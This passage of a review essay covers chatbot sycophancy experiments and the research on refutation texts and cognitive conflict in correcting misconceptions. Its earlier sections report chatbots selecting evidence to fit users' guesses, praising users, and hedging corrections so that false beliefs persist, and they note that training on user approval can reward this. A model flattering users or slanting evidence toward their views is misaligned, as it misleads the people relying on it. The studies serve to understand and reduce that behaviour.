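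Batista and Griffiths changed the secret rule to "all three numbers are even" and had a chatbot supply the triples. They recruited 557 people online. Each person saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then showed a new triple, and the person guessed and rated again. There were three rounds in all. People were randomly assigned to chatbots with different instructions. The table gives the results for four of these chatbots, with the change in confidence from the first round to the third.

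| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as people whose chatbot had no instructions on choosing triples. The second group did about as badly as people whose chatbot deliberately chose triples to fit their guesses, and both of these chatbot groups became more confident.

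#### A model of the user's belief

Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence with Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the user considers only two rules, "even numbers going up in twos" and "any three even numbers". The narrow rule fits 48 triples, and the broad one fits 125,000. If someone picks a triple at random from those that fit the rule, 8-10-12 has a probability of 1/48 under the narrow rule and 1/125,000 under the broad one. Because 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule, a sensible user who sees it should become almost certain of that rule.

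But suppose the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because she had guessed the narrow rule. It would then have shown her the same triple whichever rule was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose its example independently of her guess.

The general argument runs as follows. Write d₀ for the first triple, d₁ for the next one and h for a possible rule. After the first triple the user believes each rule with probability p(h | d₀). She states a guess h*, choosing it with that same probability, and the chatbot draws d₁ from the triples that fit h*. She then updates:

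p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum runs over all the rules h′ that she considers. Now average over many such users. The chance that the chatbot shows a given d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which is the same quantity as the bottom of the fraction. The two cancel, and what remains is

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Each user becomes more certain, but the average belief across users stays the same. If everyone starts out giving the narrow rule a 70% chance and the broad rule 30%, then after enough examples about seven in ten will be nearly sure of the narrow rule and three in ten nearly sure of the broad one. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the true rule, which is the broad one, all of them would have ended up believing it.

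In this model, a perfectly rational user comes to hold false beliefs because the chatbot selects evidence that suits the user's views. Psychologists often explain lasting false beliefs by people's habit of looking for such evidence themselves. Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic may help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes similar simulations, in which users who knew this fell into confident false beliefs much less often than users who didn't, but still more often than when the chatbot's errors had nothing to do with their views. Real users may not discount what they read as well as these simulated users did.

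#### How far the experiment supports the model

The fivefold gap is a poor measure of the harm an ordinary chatbot does. No group guessed without seeing new triples, so 5.9% may be roughly what people would have managed from 2-4-6 alone. Random even numbers are also close to ideal evidence for this puzzle. The researchers' planned comparison used triples chosen to disprove the person's guess, and it found a smaller gap (14.1% against 5.9%) that was barely statistically significant. The difference in results between triples chosen to disprove the guess and triples chosen to fit it could be due to chance.

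The evidence on confidence is stronger. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the triples fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 points when the triples did not fit. The 57-point fall with random triples is harder to interpret, because many of those people had abandoned their first guess and were rating a new one. People given random triples were also more likely to quit before the final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guesses).

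Random triples worked better than triples chosen to prove people wrong, probably because a random triple can rule out more wrong guesses at once. The triple 2-8-14 disproves "going up in twos" but still fits "going up by the same amount each time", while a random triple such as 50-12-88 rules out both. A correction about the seasons can fail in the same way if the mother gives up the idea that the Earth is nearer the Sun in June but decides that the tilt brings Europe nearer instead.

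A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about which triples to show. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples probably did more damage than the flattery did. When the researchers told a chatbot to show triples that fit a user's guess, every triple also obeyed the true rule, so developers who checked only for false statements would find nothing wrong. A model could likewise make the mother surer of the distance theory by telling her two true things, that Neptune is colder than the Earth and that a hand warms up near a stove.

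The puzzle is abstract, and the median participant finished it in under six minutes. People may be more reluctant to give up beliefs they have held for years, or may have more contrary knowledge to draw on. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.1, and their unprompted behaviour may differ.

### Agreement compared with no chatbot

Neither experiment included people who worked without a chatbot, so neither can show whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include such a group. About 1,500 Americans each worked through ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or deciding how much money to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or decided straight away.

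On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the decisions of users with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict its effect, and 82% expected it to push these users further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more supportive, it brought users' decisions together less, but it didn't drive them apart.

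Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are used to some flattery from chatbots, so they take the information and discount the slant. In their data, as in Bo and colleagues' study, frequent users of AI were less affected by it. This challenges the view that agreeable models generally entrench what people think. But a leaning formed a minute earlier, from reading a task description, is easier to shift than a misconception. People's decisions also moved closer together when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and more facts. A reply that helps the mother with her lamp but never mentions the tilt would give her no such material.

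### What users think of the model

Users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether it has misled them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people, in which replies about a personal conflict either took the person's side or disapproved of what they had done. People rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that made the same comparison for trust, they trusted the agreeing model 6–9% more, and their stated willingness to return to it was 13% higher. Many called it "objective" or "fair". The experiments included no neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from a dislike of being criticised.

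Other studies have found similar results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user disputed the model's answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%. Yet the human participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any other, and they liked the most agreeable version no better than the ordinary one. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study even found the extra-supportive chatbot less useful than the ordinary one.

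So developers may gain little approval by making an ordinary model more sycophantic, but they risk losing some by making it less sycophantic. However, policy questions and quarrels are not matters of checkable fact. Bo and colleagues' students, who were correcting code, liked both chatbots about equally, perhaps because they were less personally invested in a theory about wine data.

### Corrections mixed with praise

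Many replies neither agree outright nor correct clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* sorts the wording of replies to false statements into four types:

- **Explicit refutation** includes "that is false" and "a correction is needed".
- **Indirect pushback** includes "possibly an oversimplification" and "others argue".
- **Praise** compliments the statement, for example as "insightful" or "important".
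- **Confirmation** treats the statement as true, at least in part or in some circumstances.

A single reply can contain several types. A model might tell the mother, "What a thoughtful idea! Distance certainly affects how much heat a planet receives, though many astronomers would put more emphasis on the tilt." This reply moves from praise to confirmation to indirect pushback without ever saying that she is wrong.

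The requests for search terms or papers contained false statements taken from multiple-choice exams, and the seven models pushed back in some way in 65.3% of their replies. They combined pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all replies, which is nearly half of the replies that pushed back. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The praise or confirmation tended to come first, where a hurried reader is most likely to see it.

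Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most pushed back only indirectly. The models explicitly refuted the same statements more often when the user simply asked whether they were true, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the hedging.

These counts depend on what the researchers treated as pushback. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the phrases, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers, though generally least well on indirect pushback. It labelled only wording that comments on the user's statement, so a reply that stated the correct fact without a phrase such as "in actuality" or "however" didn't count. Some models may therefore have contradicted users more often than the 65.3% suggests, but in a way that a reader without expert knowledge could easily miss.

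### What readers made of the replies

To find out whether the wording matters, the researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. There were 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read replies with explicit refutation, with indirect pushback alone, with praise or confirmation followed by indirect pushback, or with praise or confirmation alone.

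Each person saw five false statements on subjects such as astronomy, medicine and statistics. For each one, they rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, read a real model's reply to a student who had asked for search terms about it, listed the three best terms, and rated the statement again. The researchers presented the study as a test of the search terms so that people would read for what a student would want.

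Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made beliefs more accurate. After indirect pushback alone, people called the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate in 28.7% of ratings in English and 28.6% in German. After explicit refutation, they did so in 46.7% and 43.8%. Even when a reply said several times that the statement was wrong, people called it inaccurate less than half the time.

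The percentages include people who doubted a statement before reading anything, so the gap of 15 to 18 points between the groups is more informative than either figure alone. Readers may have responded to the amount of pushback as well as its directness. The replies with explicit refutation contained several refuting phrases and could also contain indirect pushback, while those with only indirect pushback had it on at most two lines. The replies also came from different models and differed in other ways. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same reply that differ by a single sentence.

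The participants also may not have held the false beliefs themselves. They were playing a student, and some may never have seen the statement before. The researchers chose statements that at least one model had failed to challenge even when asked directly whether they were true, so these were probably harder to judge than the cause of the seasons. The study therefore measured whether readers notice a warning about an unfamiliar claim. Someone who has long believed that summer comes from being closer to the sun might notice a contradiction more readily, or might resist it more. Participants gave their second rating right after reading, so the study doesn't show how many still doubted the statement a week later.

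Among the Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that opened with praise or confirmation and then pushed back indirectly significantly lowered belief in the false statements. Chinese readers may recognise praise followed by a reservation as a polite way of saying no, but that wouldn't explain why explicit refutation worked less well. The Chinese speakers were also better educated on average than the other participants, and they judged a partly different set of statements. With about 25 people in each group, the result could well be due to chance, and the study would need to be repeated on a larger scale before anyone could draw a conclusion about Chinese readers.

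The small groups make the English and German figures imprecise too. The participants were paid and often evaluate AI for a living, so they may read more carefully than real users, who would then miss even more. The researchers left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' replies in those languages often sounded unnatural, so the study has no data on readers of two of the languages in which models hedged most.

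### When the model passes and the user is still wrong

A sycophancy test that checks only whether a reply pushes back on a false statement would give a perfect score both to a model that always hints that something is wrong and to one that always says so outright. But if the English speakers' ratings are a fair guide, about 29 of 100 readers would judge the statement inaccurate after reading a hint, compared with 47 of 100 after reading an outright correction. A developer who trained for the test score would have no reason to prefer the second model. If people's preferences also counted, the first model might well score higher, since raters of advice tend to choose replies that hedge.

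*Pushback in a Haystack* made models push back more often by starting their replies with "Wait a minute", but it also didn't test whether this changed what readers believed.

Testing only what a model says can also understate how much it helps users. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot favoured its users' leanings in nearly every task, so it would be rated sycophantic in a test of its wording. But on average, its users still gave more accurate answers than people who had no chatbot. Evaluators therefore need to question users to find out whether they have been corrected.

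Even a clear correction that the user notices may not change their mind. One student in Bo and colleagues' study was convinced that the income program was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns). The corrective chatbot said directly that it was. The student dismissed this, ignored the suggested fix, and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because it had insisted that the program was overfitting. If a model were trained on users' ratings, that rating would count against the correct answer.

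## Refutation: naming the error, rejecting it and explaining

A refutation text states a misconception, rejects it outright and gives the correct account. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* includes an example about blood entering a narrow section of a vessel. The example opens with the common belief that the blood slows down there, as cars do when a road narrows. It then rejects this belief because blood is a liquid and can't be compressed. Finally, it explains that the blood speeds up because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening in the same time.

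### The same correction in five forms

A model could answer the mother's remark about the seasons with a refutation or in several other ways:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain exposition | "Summer comes because the Earth's axis is tilted. In June our half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so it gets more direct sunlight and longer days." |
| Bare contradiction | "The Earth is not nearer the Sun in summer." |
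| Two-sided text | "Some people explain summer by the Earth's distance from the Sun. Others explain it by the tilt of the axis, which gives our half of the planet more direct sunlight and longer days in June." |
| Advance warning | "The children may hear that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun. That is false. Summer comes because the axis is tilted, which gives us more direct sunlight and longer days in June." |
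| Refutation | "You wrote that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun. Many people think so, but it is wrong: the Earth is nearest the Sun in January. Summer comes because the axis is tilted, which gives us more direct sunlight and longer days in June." |

Most textbooks offer plain exposition, and most experiments use it as the control text. Every sentence in it is true, but the mother could accept all of it and still think the tilt works by bringing Europe nearer the Sun.

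A bare contradiction leaves her with no explanation of summer. In experiments with news reports, a simple retraction typically only halves how often people keep referring to the false information. Asterhan and Resnick (2019) note that refutation texts work better when they include evidence for the scientific account and connect the evidence to that account.

A two-sided text presents both the misconception and the correct account but doesn't say which is right. It resembles the indirect pushback that models often use, such as "others argue". Experiments on airflow suggest that this omission matters. In *The Influences of Text and Reader Characteristics on Learning From Refutations*, Braasch, Goldman and Wiley (2013) first compared a text that contrasted the misconception with the correct account and a text that gave the correct account twice. Readers learned about equally from both. In a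 second experiment, readers with misconceptions learned more from a traditional refutation text than from the text that repeated the correct account. Neither experiment compared the contrasting text directly with the refutation text, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Researchers use the term prebunking, as opposed to debunking, for warning people about a false claim they may not have encountered yet. The same text can do either, depending on what the reader already believes. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* describes an experiment in which students read misinformation about water fluoridation and either a refutation or a text with only the facts. Students learned something in every condition. Those who read the misinformation first and then only the facts did worst, while those who read the refutation had fewer misconceptions whether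 it came before or after the misinformation.

A closely related format, the conceptual change text, begins by asking the reader for a prediction. A model would do this if it asked the mother when Australia has summer before mentioning the tilt.

### The average benefit

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have compared refutation texts with other texts that contain the same scientific information. Danielson and colleagues found 71 articles, written between 1986 and 2021, with 10,265 participants in all. The smaller analysis, by Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, covered 44 comparisons and 3,869 participants. Both report effect sizes as g:

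| | Danielson and colleagues | Schroeder and Kucera |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.26 to 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| Published work | 0.39 | 0.45 (journal articles) |
| Unpublished work | 0.31 | 0.11 (dissertations and theses) |

The first figure, 0.37, is for accurate beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of readers of the other text. Inaccurate beliefs fell by a similar amount (0.38), though only ten studies measured them. Refutation texts had no reliable effect on readers' emotions or attitudes.

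The two analyses searched the same literature and must share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The low figure for dissertations suggests that journals may favour experiments that worked. Schroeder and Kucera also used trim and fill, a standard adjustment that estimates how many disappointing results are missing and adds them back. It added ten results and lowered the average to 0.28. Danielson and colleagues found less sign of this bias, and the gap between the published and unpublished studies in their analysis could be due to chance. A true average of around 0.3 would fit both analyses.

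The advantage of refutation texts probably isn't due to their length. They tend to be longer than the texts they are compared with, but Schroeder and Kucera found an effect of 0.45 among comparisons where the two texts differed in length by less than 10%.

### Why the average is a poor forecast

The confidence interval in the table shows only how precisely the researchers know the average effect. To estimate what to expect from the next refutation someone writes, Danielson and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of new comparisons. It runs from −0.53 to 1.26.

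A refutation would be much better than plain exposition at the top of that range and clearly worse at the bottom. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.37, about one in five is below zero. The spread should reflect real differences between texts, topics, readers or tests rather than small samples, because a prediction interval describes the effects that studies would find with unlimited participants.

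The researchers examined 26 moderators, meaning features of a study that might make the effect larger or smaller, but none explained the variation. These included the scientific field, how controversial the topic was, the readers' age and sex, how well the sentences connected, and the type and timing of the test. One of the team commented that refutation texts seem to work whatever the conditions.

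Danielson and colleagues read these results as a sign that refutation has a modest and stable benefit almost everywhere. This seems too generous, because a stable benefit would give a narrow prediction interval. The analysis shows that the effect varies a great deal, and nobody yet knows why. It also had little chance of detecting the effects of some moderators, since only five studies came from outside North America and Europe.

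One of the null results is that refutation had about the same average effect in studies that excluded people with highly accurate beliefs (0.36) as in the other studies (0.38). This is hard to explain if refutation works by making readers confront a misconception, because it should then help most when they hold one.

The study setting matters for chat models because people usually read a model's reply on their own and outside any course. In the four studies closest to that, with no teacher or researcher present, the effect of refutation was 0.24 and not statistically significant. But when Danielson and colleagues analysed changes from pre-test to post-test, the effect in such settings was 0.58. With so few studies, either estimate could be far from the true effect.

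### Few topics, pre-tests and early tests

In a critical review, Zengilowski and colleagues (2021) questioned how far the research supports refutation texts. Danielson and colleagues designed their meta-analysis partly as a reply, and it addresses some of the criticisms better than others.

#### Too few topics

Six topics, including evolution, vaccines and the seasons, accounted for nearly half of the articles that Zengilowski and colleagues reviewed. Most studies also used only one topic and one set of texts. If a text that refutes one physics error works well, the reason could be the refutation or the quality of the writing.

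Danielson and colleagues found fairly similar benefits in physics (0.54), life sciences (0.43), geosciences (0.40) and social science (0.34). Refutation is therefore unlikely to work in only one field, though they didn't compare particular concepts within each field. Pooling studies also can't fix the problem of single texts. Fixing it requires experiments in which the same people read about several topics, and two such experiments disagree.

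In the first, Mason and Geller had 95 undergraduates judge six false statements about science. Each student read refutation texts on three of them and expository texts on the other three. The two versions of a text were nearly identical, except that the expository one didn't state and reject the misconception. Before reading, students endorsed 61% of the statements they were about to see refuted and 66% of the others. These figures fell to 21% and 40% immediately after reading, and were 29% and 45% two weeks later. The benefit of refutation didn't differ detectably between topics, though a study of this size could easily miss such differences.

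In the second, 157 students read about ten topics in physics, astronomy, genetics, economics and geography. Yazbec and colleagues matched the length of the two versions almost to the word. Scores rose after both versions, with no reliable difference between them overall or in any of the five fields.

The control texts may have contributed to this result. One refutation text said that many people wrongly think red stars are hotter than blue ones. The matching expository text said that the question "is not that clear to the casual stargazer", which also gives readers a reason to doubt their first guess. Mason and Geller's comparison isolates the refutation better, but their refutation texts were also slightly longer. The prediction interval is so wide that it is not surprising for two careful experiments to get different results.

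#### Pre-tests that may help

Only 14% of the articles in the critical review used no pre-test. A pre-test question about the seasons brings the distance theory to mind just before the reader meets the correct account, which might produce co-activation without any refutation. Trying to answer questions before reading can also improve learning more generally, according to research reviewed in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning* (Hausman and Rhodes, 2018), though as the title suggests, it doesn't always.

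Danielson and colleagues calculated the benefit of refutation from post-test scores alone (0.37) and from changes since the pre-test (0.36). The similarity of these figures can't show whether taking a pre-test affects the benefit, because for 98 of the 222 effects behind the first figure, readers had also taken a pre-test, even though the calculation ignored their scores on it.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues, described in the meta-analysis, gives a better answer. It used a Solomon four-group design, in which only some readers of each text take a pre-test. The pre-test helped, but refutation texts still worked better than expository ones.

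A user who types out a false belief has in effect taken a pre-test. The mother already has the distance theory in mind when she reads the reply, so a plain explanation of the tilt might work better for her than for someone who opens a textbook at random.

#### Little evidence beyond the first test

The critical review found mixed evidence on whether the benefit lasts. Schroeder and Kucera grouped their comparisons by the delay before the test:

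| Time of test | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 11 | 0.38 |
| 8 days to 1 month | 13 | 0.43 |
| More than 1 month | 2 | 0.56 |

These numbers show no decline up to a month. However, each row comes from different experiments, so the table doesn't follow the same readers over time, and two comparisons are very little evidence of what happens after a month.

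Danielson and colleagues also found that timing made no significant difference. They measured the delay in minutes and report the change in effect per minute as −0.000, but that rounding could conceal a large decline. If the effect shrank by 0.2 over two weeks, more than half of the average benefit, the loss per minute would be about 0.00001 and would also appear as −0.000. The published figures therefore don't show how much fading the analysis can rule out.

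Individual studies differ on how long the advantage lasts. Mason and Geller's students kept most of it for two weeks, while the working teachers who read refutations of educational myths had lost it after a month. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports that readers could apply what they had learned to another text soon afterwards, but not after a longer delay. The later meta-analysis therefore only partly answers the critics on durability.

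### A trial in which refutation added nothing

The medical physiology trial shows how a reasonable refutation can fail to help. It took place during the first seminar of a compulsory course at Leiden University Medical Center, a few days after the 161 first-year students had attended a lecture on blood flow, pressure and resistance. The researchers gave refutation texts to six of the 12 seminar groups and standard texts to the other six.

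Every student answered four multiple-choice questions, read one text about each, and then answered four new questions on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct only if the student also picked the right explanation for it. Students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (a complete guess) to 5 (almost certain). They also had a sheet of the relevant facts, to reduce mistakes caused by not knowing them.

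The standard texts, which explained the right answer, averaged 177 words, and adding the refutation brought the average to 226. Students had four minutes for each text.

| | Refutation text (80 students) | Standard text (81 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 36.3% | 34.3% |
| Correct after reading | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Confidence before reading | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| Confidence after reading | 3.52 | 3.58 |

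Both groups improved by nearly 23 percentage points, and the refutation made no detectable difference to scores or confidence. A trial with about 80 students per group could miss a small benefit, but a benefit much larger than the 0.37 average would be hard to reconcile with these scores.

The researchers offer several explanations. The right answer and its explanation may have been enough for students to notice the conflict with what they had thought. Each refutation text also dealt with only one common error, so it would have missed students who had made a different one. And the errors may have been what Chi calls flawed mental models rather than single false beliefs.

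Another possible reason is that the wrong explanations in the test's multiple-choice questions were common misconceptions. A student in the control group might choose the explanation that blood slows down, and then read that it speeds up and why. She would know she had been wrong without anyone telling her. In that situation the standard text already had much of the effect of a refutation, as critics of pre-tests would expect.

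Students in the Leiden trial also corrected a smaller share of the errors they had been confident about, and naming the error didn't help with these. The refutation group corrected 35.8% of them and 61.0% of the others, compared with 40.3% and 66.0% for students who read the standard text. However, *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions held with high confidence* (2015) reports in its title that refutations work better on confidently held misconceptions.

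### Do refutations backfire?

A correction backfires if it leaves people believing the false claim more strongly than before. A negative effect in the meta-analyses is different because it only means that the other text did better, and readers of both texts may have improved.

In 2012, Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed three ways a correction might backfire. One of these, the familiarity effect, is the most obvious worry for anyone writing a refutation, because a refutation starts by repeating the false claim. Readers may later find the claim familiar and forget that it was false. In the worst case, someone who had never heard the false claim that vaccines cause infertility would pick it up from the correction.

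In a third experiment by Braasch and colleagues, people whose ideas about airflow were already largely accurate read texts that presented misconceptions, and their performance remained largely accurate. The fluoridation experiment is also reassuring, since students who read the refutation before the misinformation ended up with fewer misconceptions.

The overkill effect would occur if a correction contained so many counterarguments that the reader found it too complicated and kept the simpler false belief. There is less evidence on this effect. Both meta-analyses found that the difference in length between the two texts didn't matter, but a long text may contain only one argument, so this finding hardly tests the idea.

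The worldview effect concerns beliefs that are part of a person's identity. A student who sees evolution as an attack on her religion might argue against the correction and end up more convinced that evolution is wrong. If this were common, refutation should do badly on controversial topics such as evolution, climate change and vaccines. Danielson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 on controversial topics and 0.39 on others, a difference that was not significant. These averages could still hide a minority of readers who became more convinced of their original beliefs.

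Researchers now mostly think that backfire effects, in which a refutation strengthens the misconception, are rare and small. In Schroeder and Kucera's analysis, plain exposition did better than refutation in only five of the 44 comparisons, and none of those five differences was statistically significant. If refutations often backfired, plain exposition should have done better more often.

Researchers disagree about how much corrections help. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) is by researchers whose earlier findings some papers had cited as evidence that corrections don't work. They say they never suggested this, and that the effect is significant but small. By their count, only six of 52 papers had misread them this way, while their critics had counted 18.

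The familiarity effect is barely a concern when a model replies to the mother, because she stated the claim herself. The risk is greater when a model guesses at a misconception. If a user asks only why summer is warm, and the model begins by denying that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, it may introduce an idea the user never had. The airflow experiment suggests that this would do little harm, but it would waste the user's time.

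### From a printed page to a chat reply

The three-part structure is easy to use in a chat. A model has an advantage over a printed text, whose writer has to guess what readers believe. The Leiden researchers suspected that their texts missed some students' errors. A model can respond to the error a user has made, and if the user's remark is ambiguous, it can ask what they meant.

In a chat, the conversation can also continue after the refutation. Danielson and colleagues don't recommend teaching science through texts alone, and suggest that teachers use refutations to start a discussion. The mother could ask why the tilt matters more than distance, or the model could ask her to predict the seasons on a planet with an upright axis.

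However, we can't tell from the meta-analysis how well this would work. Danielson and colleagues excluded every study in which learners had a back-and-forth discussion with a teacher, another student or a computer tutor, because such studies were few and the discussions differed greatly. So the figure of 0.37 applies to people reading a fixed text. Conversation might increase the benefit, since users can ask about whatever they didn't follow, or reduce it, since they can object until the model gives in.

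The refutation in the table of replies to the mother is also shorter than the texts used in the studies, at fewer than 50 words. Mason and Geller's texts had between 250 and 450 words, and those of Yazbec and colleagues had nearly 350, each on a single misconception. A short correction is easier to read, but it leaves out most of the supporting explanation that is supposed to help the new idea prevail over the misconception.

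People in these experiments also knew they were there to read the text, whereas the mother wants a class activity. The closest evidence comes from *Pushback in a Haystack*, in which people read chat replies, but that study compared explicit refutation with hints and praise, not with a clear explanation that never mentioned the error.

The missing experiment would make that comparison with people who hold a misconception and want help with a task that depends on it. It would test their beliefs the same day and again some weeks later.

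## Cognitive conflict and the discomfort of being corrected

Cognitive conflict is a person's recognition that an observation or argument contradicts what they believe. Posner and colleagues thought that people give up an idea only once they are dissatisfied with it, and conflict is the usual way to make them dissatisfied. This sounds unpleasant, and if a correction has to be unpleasant to work, a model trained on users' approval will tend to learn to avoid such corrections.

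A model can contradict a user without causing cognitive conflict, because the user may not notice. Muller and Sharma (2007), in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, describe students at the University of Sydney who watched a short video about forces. Many students think that a hand pushing a book across a table at a steady speed must push harder than friction pushes back. The narrator explained that the two forces are equal. Afterwards, students reported that the video had presented their own view. They had remembered the part that fitted it, that the hand must push harder than friction to start the book moving.

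Conflict also differs from confusion. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, tentatively class confusion as an emotion people feel when new information clashes with what they know or doesn't fit into it. The mother might notice that January is the wrong month for her theory, see why at once, and never feel confused. A reply full of unfamiliar terms could confuse her without contradicting anything she believes.

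Embarrassment is different because it concerns how she looks to other people. She would probably be embarrassed if another parent corrected her in front of the class, and less so if a chatbot corrected her in private. Embarrassment might make her drop the subject without working out what she got wrong.

### A prediction that fails

Teachers often create conflict by asking for a prediction, showing a result that violates it, and then explaining the result. A model could begin by asking the mother in which month the Earth is nearest the Sun. On her theory, the answer is June or July. The model would then tell her that it is early January, in the middle of Europe's winter, and explain that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons.

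To make a prediction, she has to work out what her theory implies. If she only reads that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, she may not connect the date with her theory, or may feel that she would have said January herself. Once she has typed "June", she has a wrong prediction to explain.

The date would probably surprise her less than a classroom demonstration, because she has to take it on trust. A sceptical user could compare photographs taken through the same lens, in which the Sun is about 3% wider in January than in July. The fact also has to suit the person. In Sydney, January is summer, so the date would seem to confirm the distance theory. A model replying to someone there would do better to ask why Europe is warm in July, when the Earth is farthest from the Sun.

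This sequence takes at least two replies, but the mother only asked for a class activity. One solution is to build the prediction into the activity by having the children vote on the month before anyone tells them the answer.

### Seven responses to a contrary fact

Conflict often fails because people have many ways of dealing with a contrary fact. In 1993, Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven responses to data that contradict a person's theory. The examples here apply their list to the January date:

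| Response | What the mother might think |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Nothing; she skips to the activity |
| Reject it | The chatbot has got the date wrong |
| Exclude it | That is a fact about orbits, and my question was about weather |
| Put it aside | Odd, but there must be an explanation |
| Reinterpret it | The date is for the planet as a whole, and Europe must be nearer in June |
| Adjust the theory slightly | Distance causes the seasons, but the Earth takes six months to warm up |
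| Change the theory | Something other than distance must cause the seasons |

Only the last of these involves giving up the misconception. The list doesn't show how common each response is, but rejection may well be more common with chat models than with textbooks, since users know that models make mistakes. The student in Bo and colleagues' experiment who insisted that his or her program wasn't overfitting was rejecting a correct statement.

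Each response calls for a different reply. If she rejects the date, the model can point her to NASA. If she suggests a six-month delay, it can ask why Australia and Europe don't have summer at the same time, since a delay in warming the whole planet would affect both. But the model can adapt like this only if she types what she thinks.

Margarita Limón's 2001 review of classroom research helps explain why teachers have had mixed results with cognitive conflict. A contradiction that strikes the teacher may mean little to the student, depending on what she already knows, how much she cares about the topic and what she thinks knowledge is like. For example, a student who has never thought about orbits may find it only mildly interesting that Earth is closest to the Sun in January.

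### Does conflict improve learning?

In 1993, Barbara Guzzetti and colleagues published an early meta-analysis of experiments from reading research and science education. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) report in *Saying the wrong thing* that the meta-analysis's findings on texts were not uniform, but that people generally learned more from texts designed to create conflict than from other texts. The newer meta-analyses of refutation texts have similar results. Neither result shows that conflict caused the extra learning, because a refutation also supplies the right answer and draws attention to it.

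Directness also seems to matter. A later study by Guzzetti and colleagues followed students over several months and found that refutation texts caused cognitive conflict and helped students towards the scientific view. But when the refutation wasn't direct enough, some students found support for their misconceptions in the texts. Users could misread a chat model's hedged correction in the same way.

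Guzzetti and colleagues also criticised physics education researchers for changing several things at once. A lesson designed to create conflict may also include group discussion, hands-on work and more feedback from the teacher, any of which could explain why students learn more.

Muller and colleagues used videos to try to isolate the effect of bringing up misconceptions. They randomly assigned first-year physics students at Sydney to one of four videos on Newton's first and second laws, which the students watched online in their own time. All four contained the same correct physics. One was a plain lecture, and another added interesting facts that the test didn't cover, such as why beginners might juggle scarves. In a third, the refutation video, the speaker also stated common misconceptions and explained what was wrong with them.

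In the dialogue video, an actor plays a student with the same misconceptions. He says, for example, that a juggler's hand gives a ball a force that fades as the ball rises, until the force balances gravity at the top. The tutor asks why, in that case, the ball doesn't keep doing what it is doing. The student can't answer, and they work through the problem together.

The students answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after their video:

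| Video | Length | Median before | Median after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lecture | 7:02 | 8.0 | 9 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with extra facts | 11:22 | 8.0 | 12 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 7.5 | 14 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 8.5 | 16 | 4.77 |

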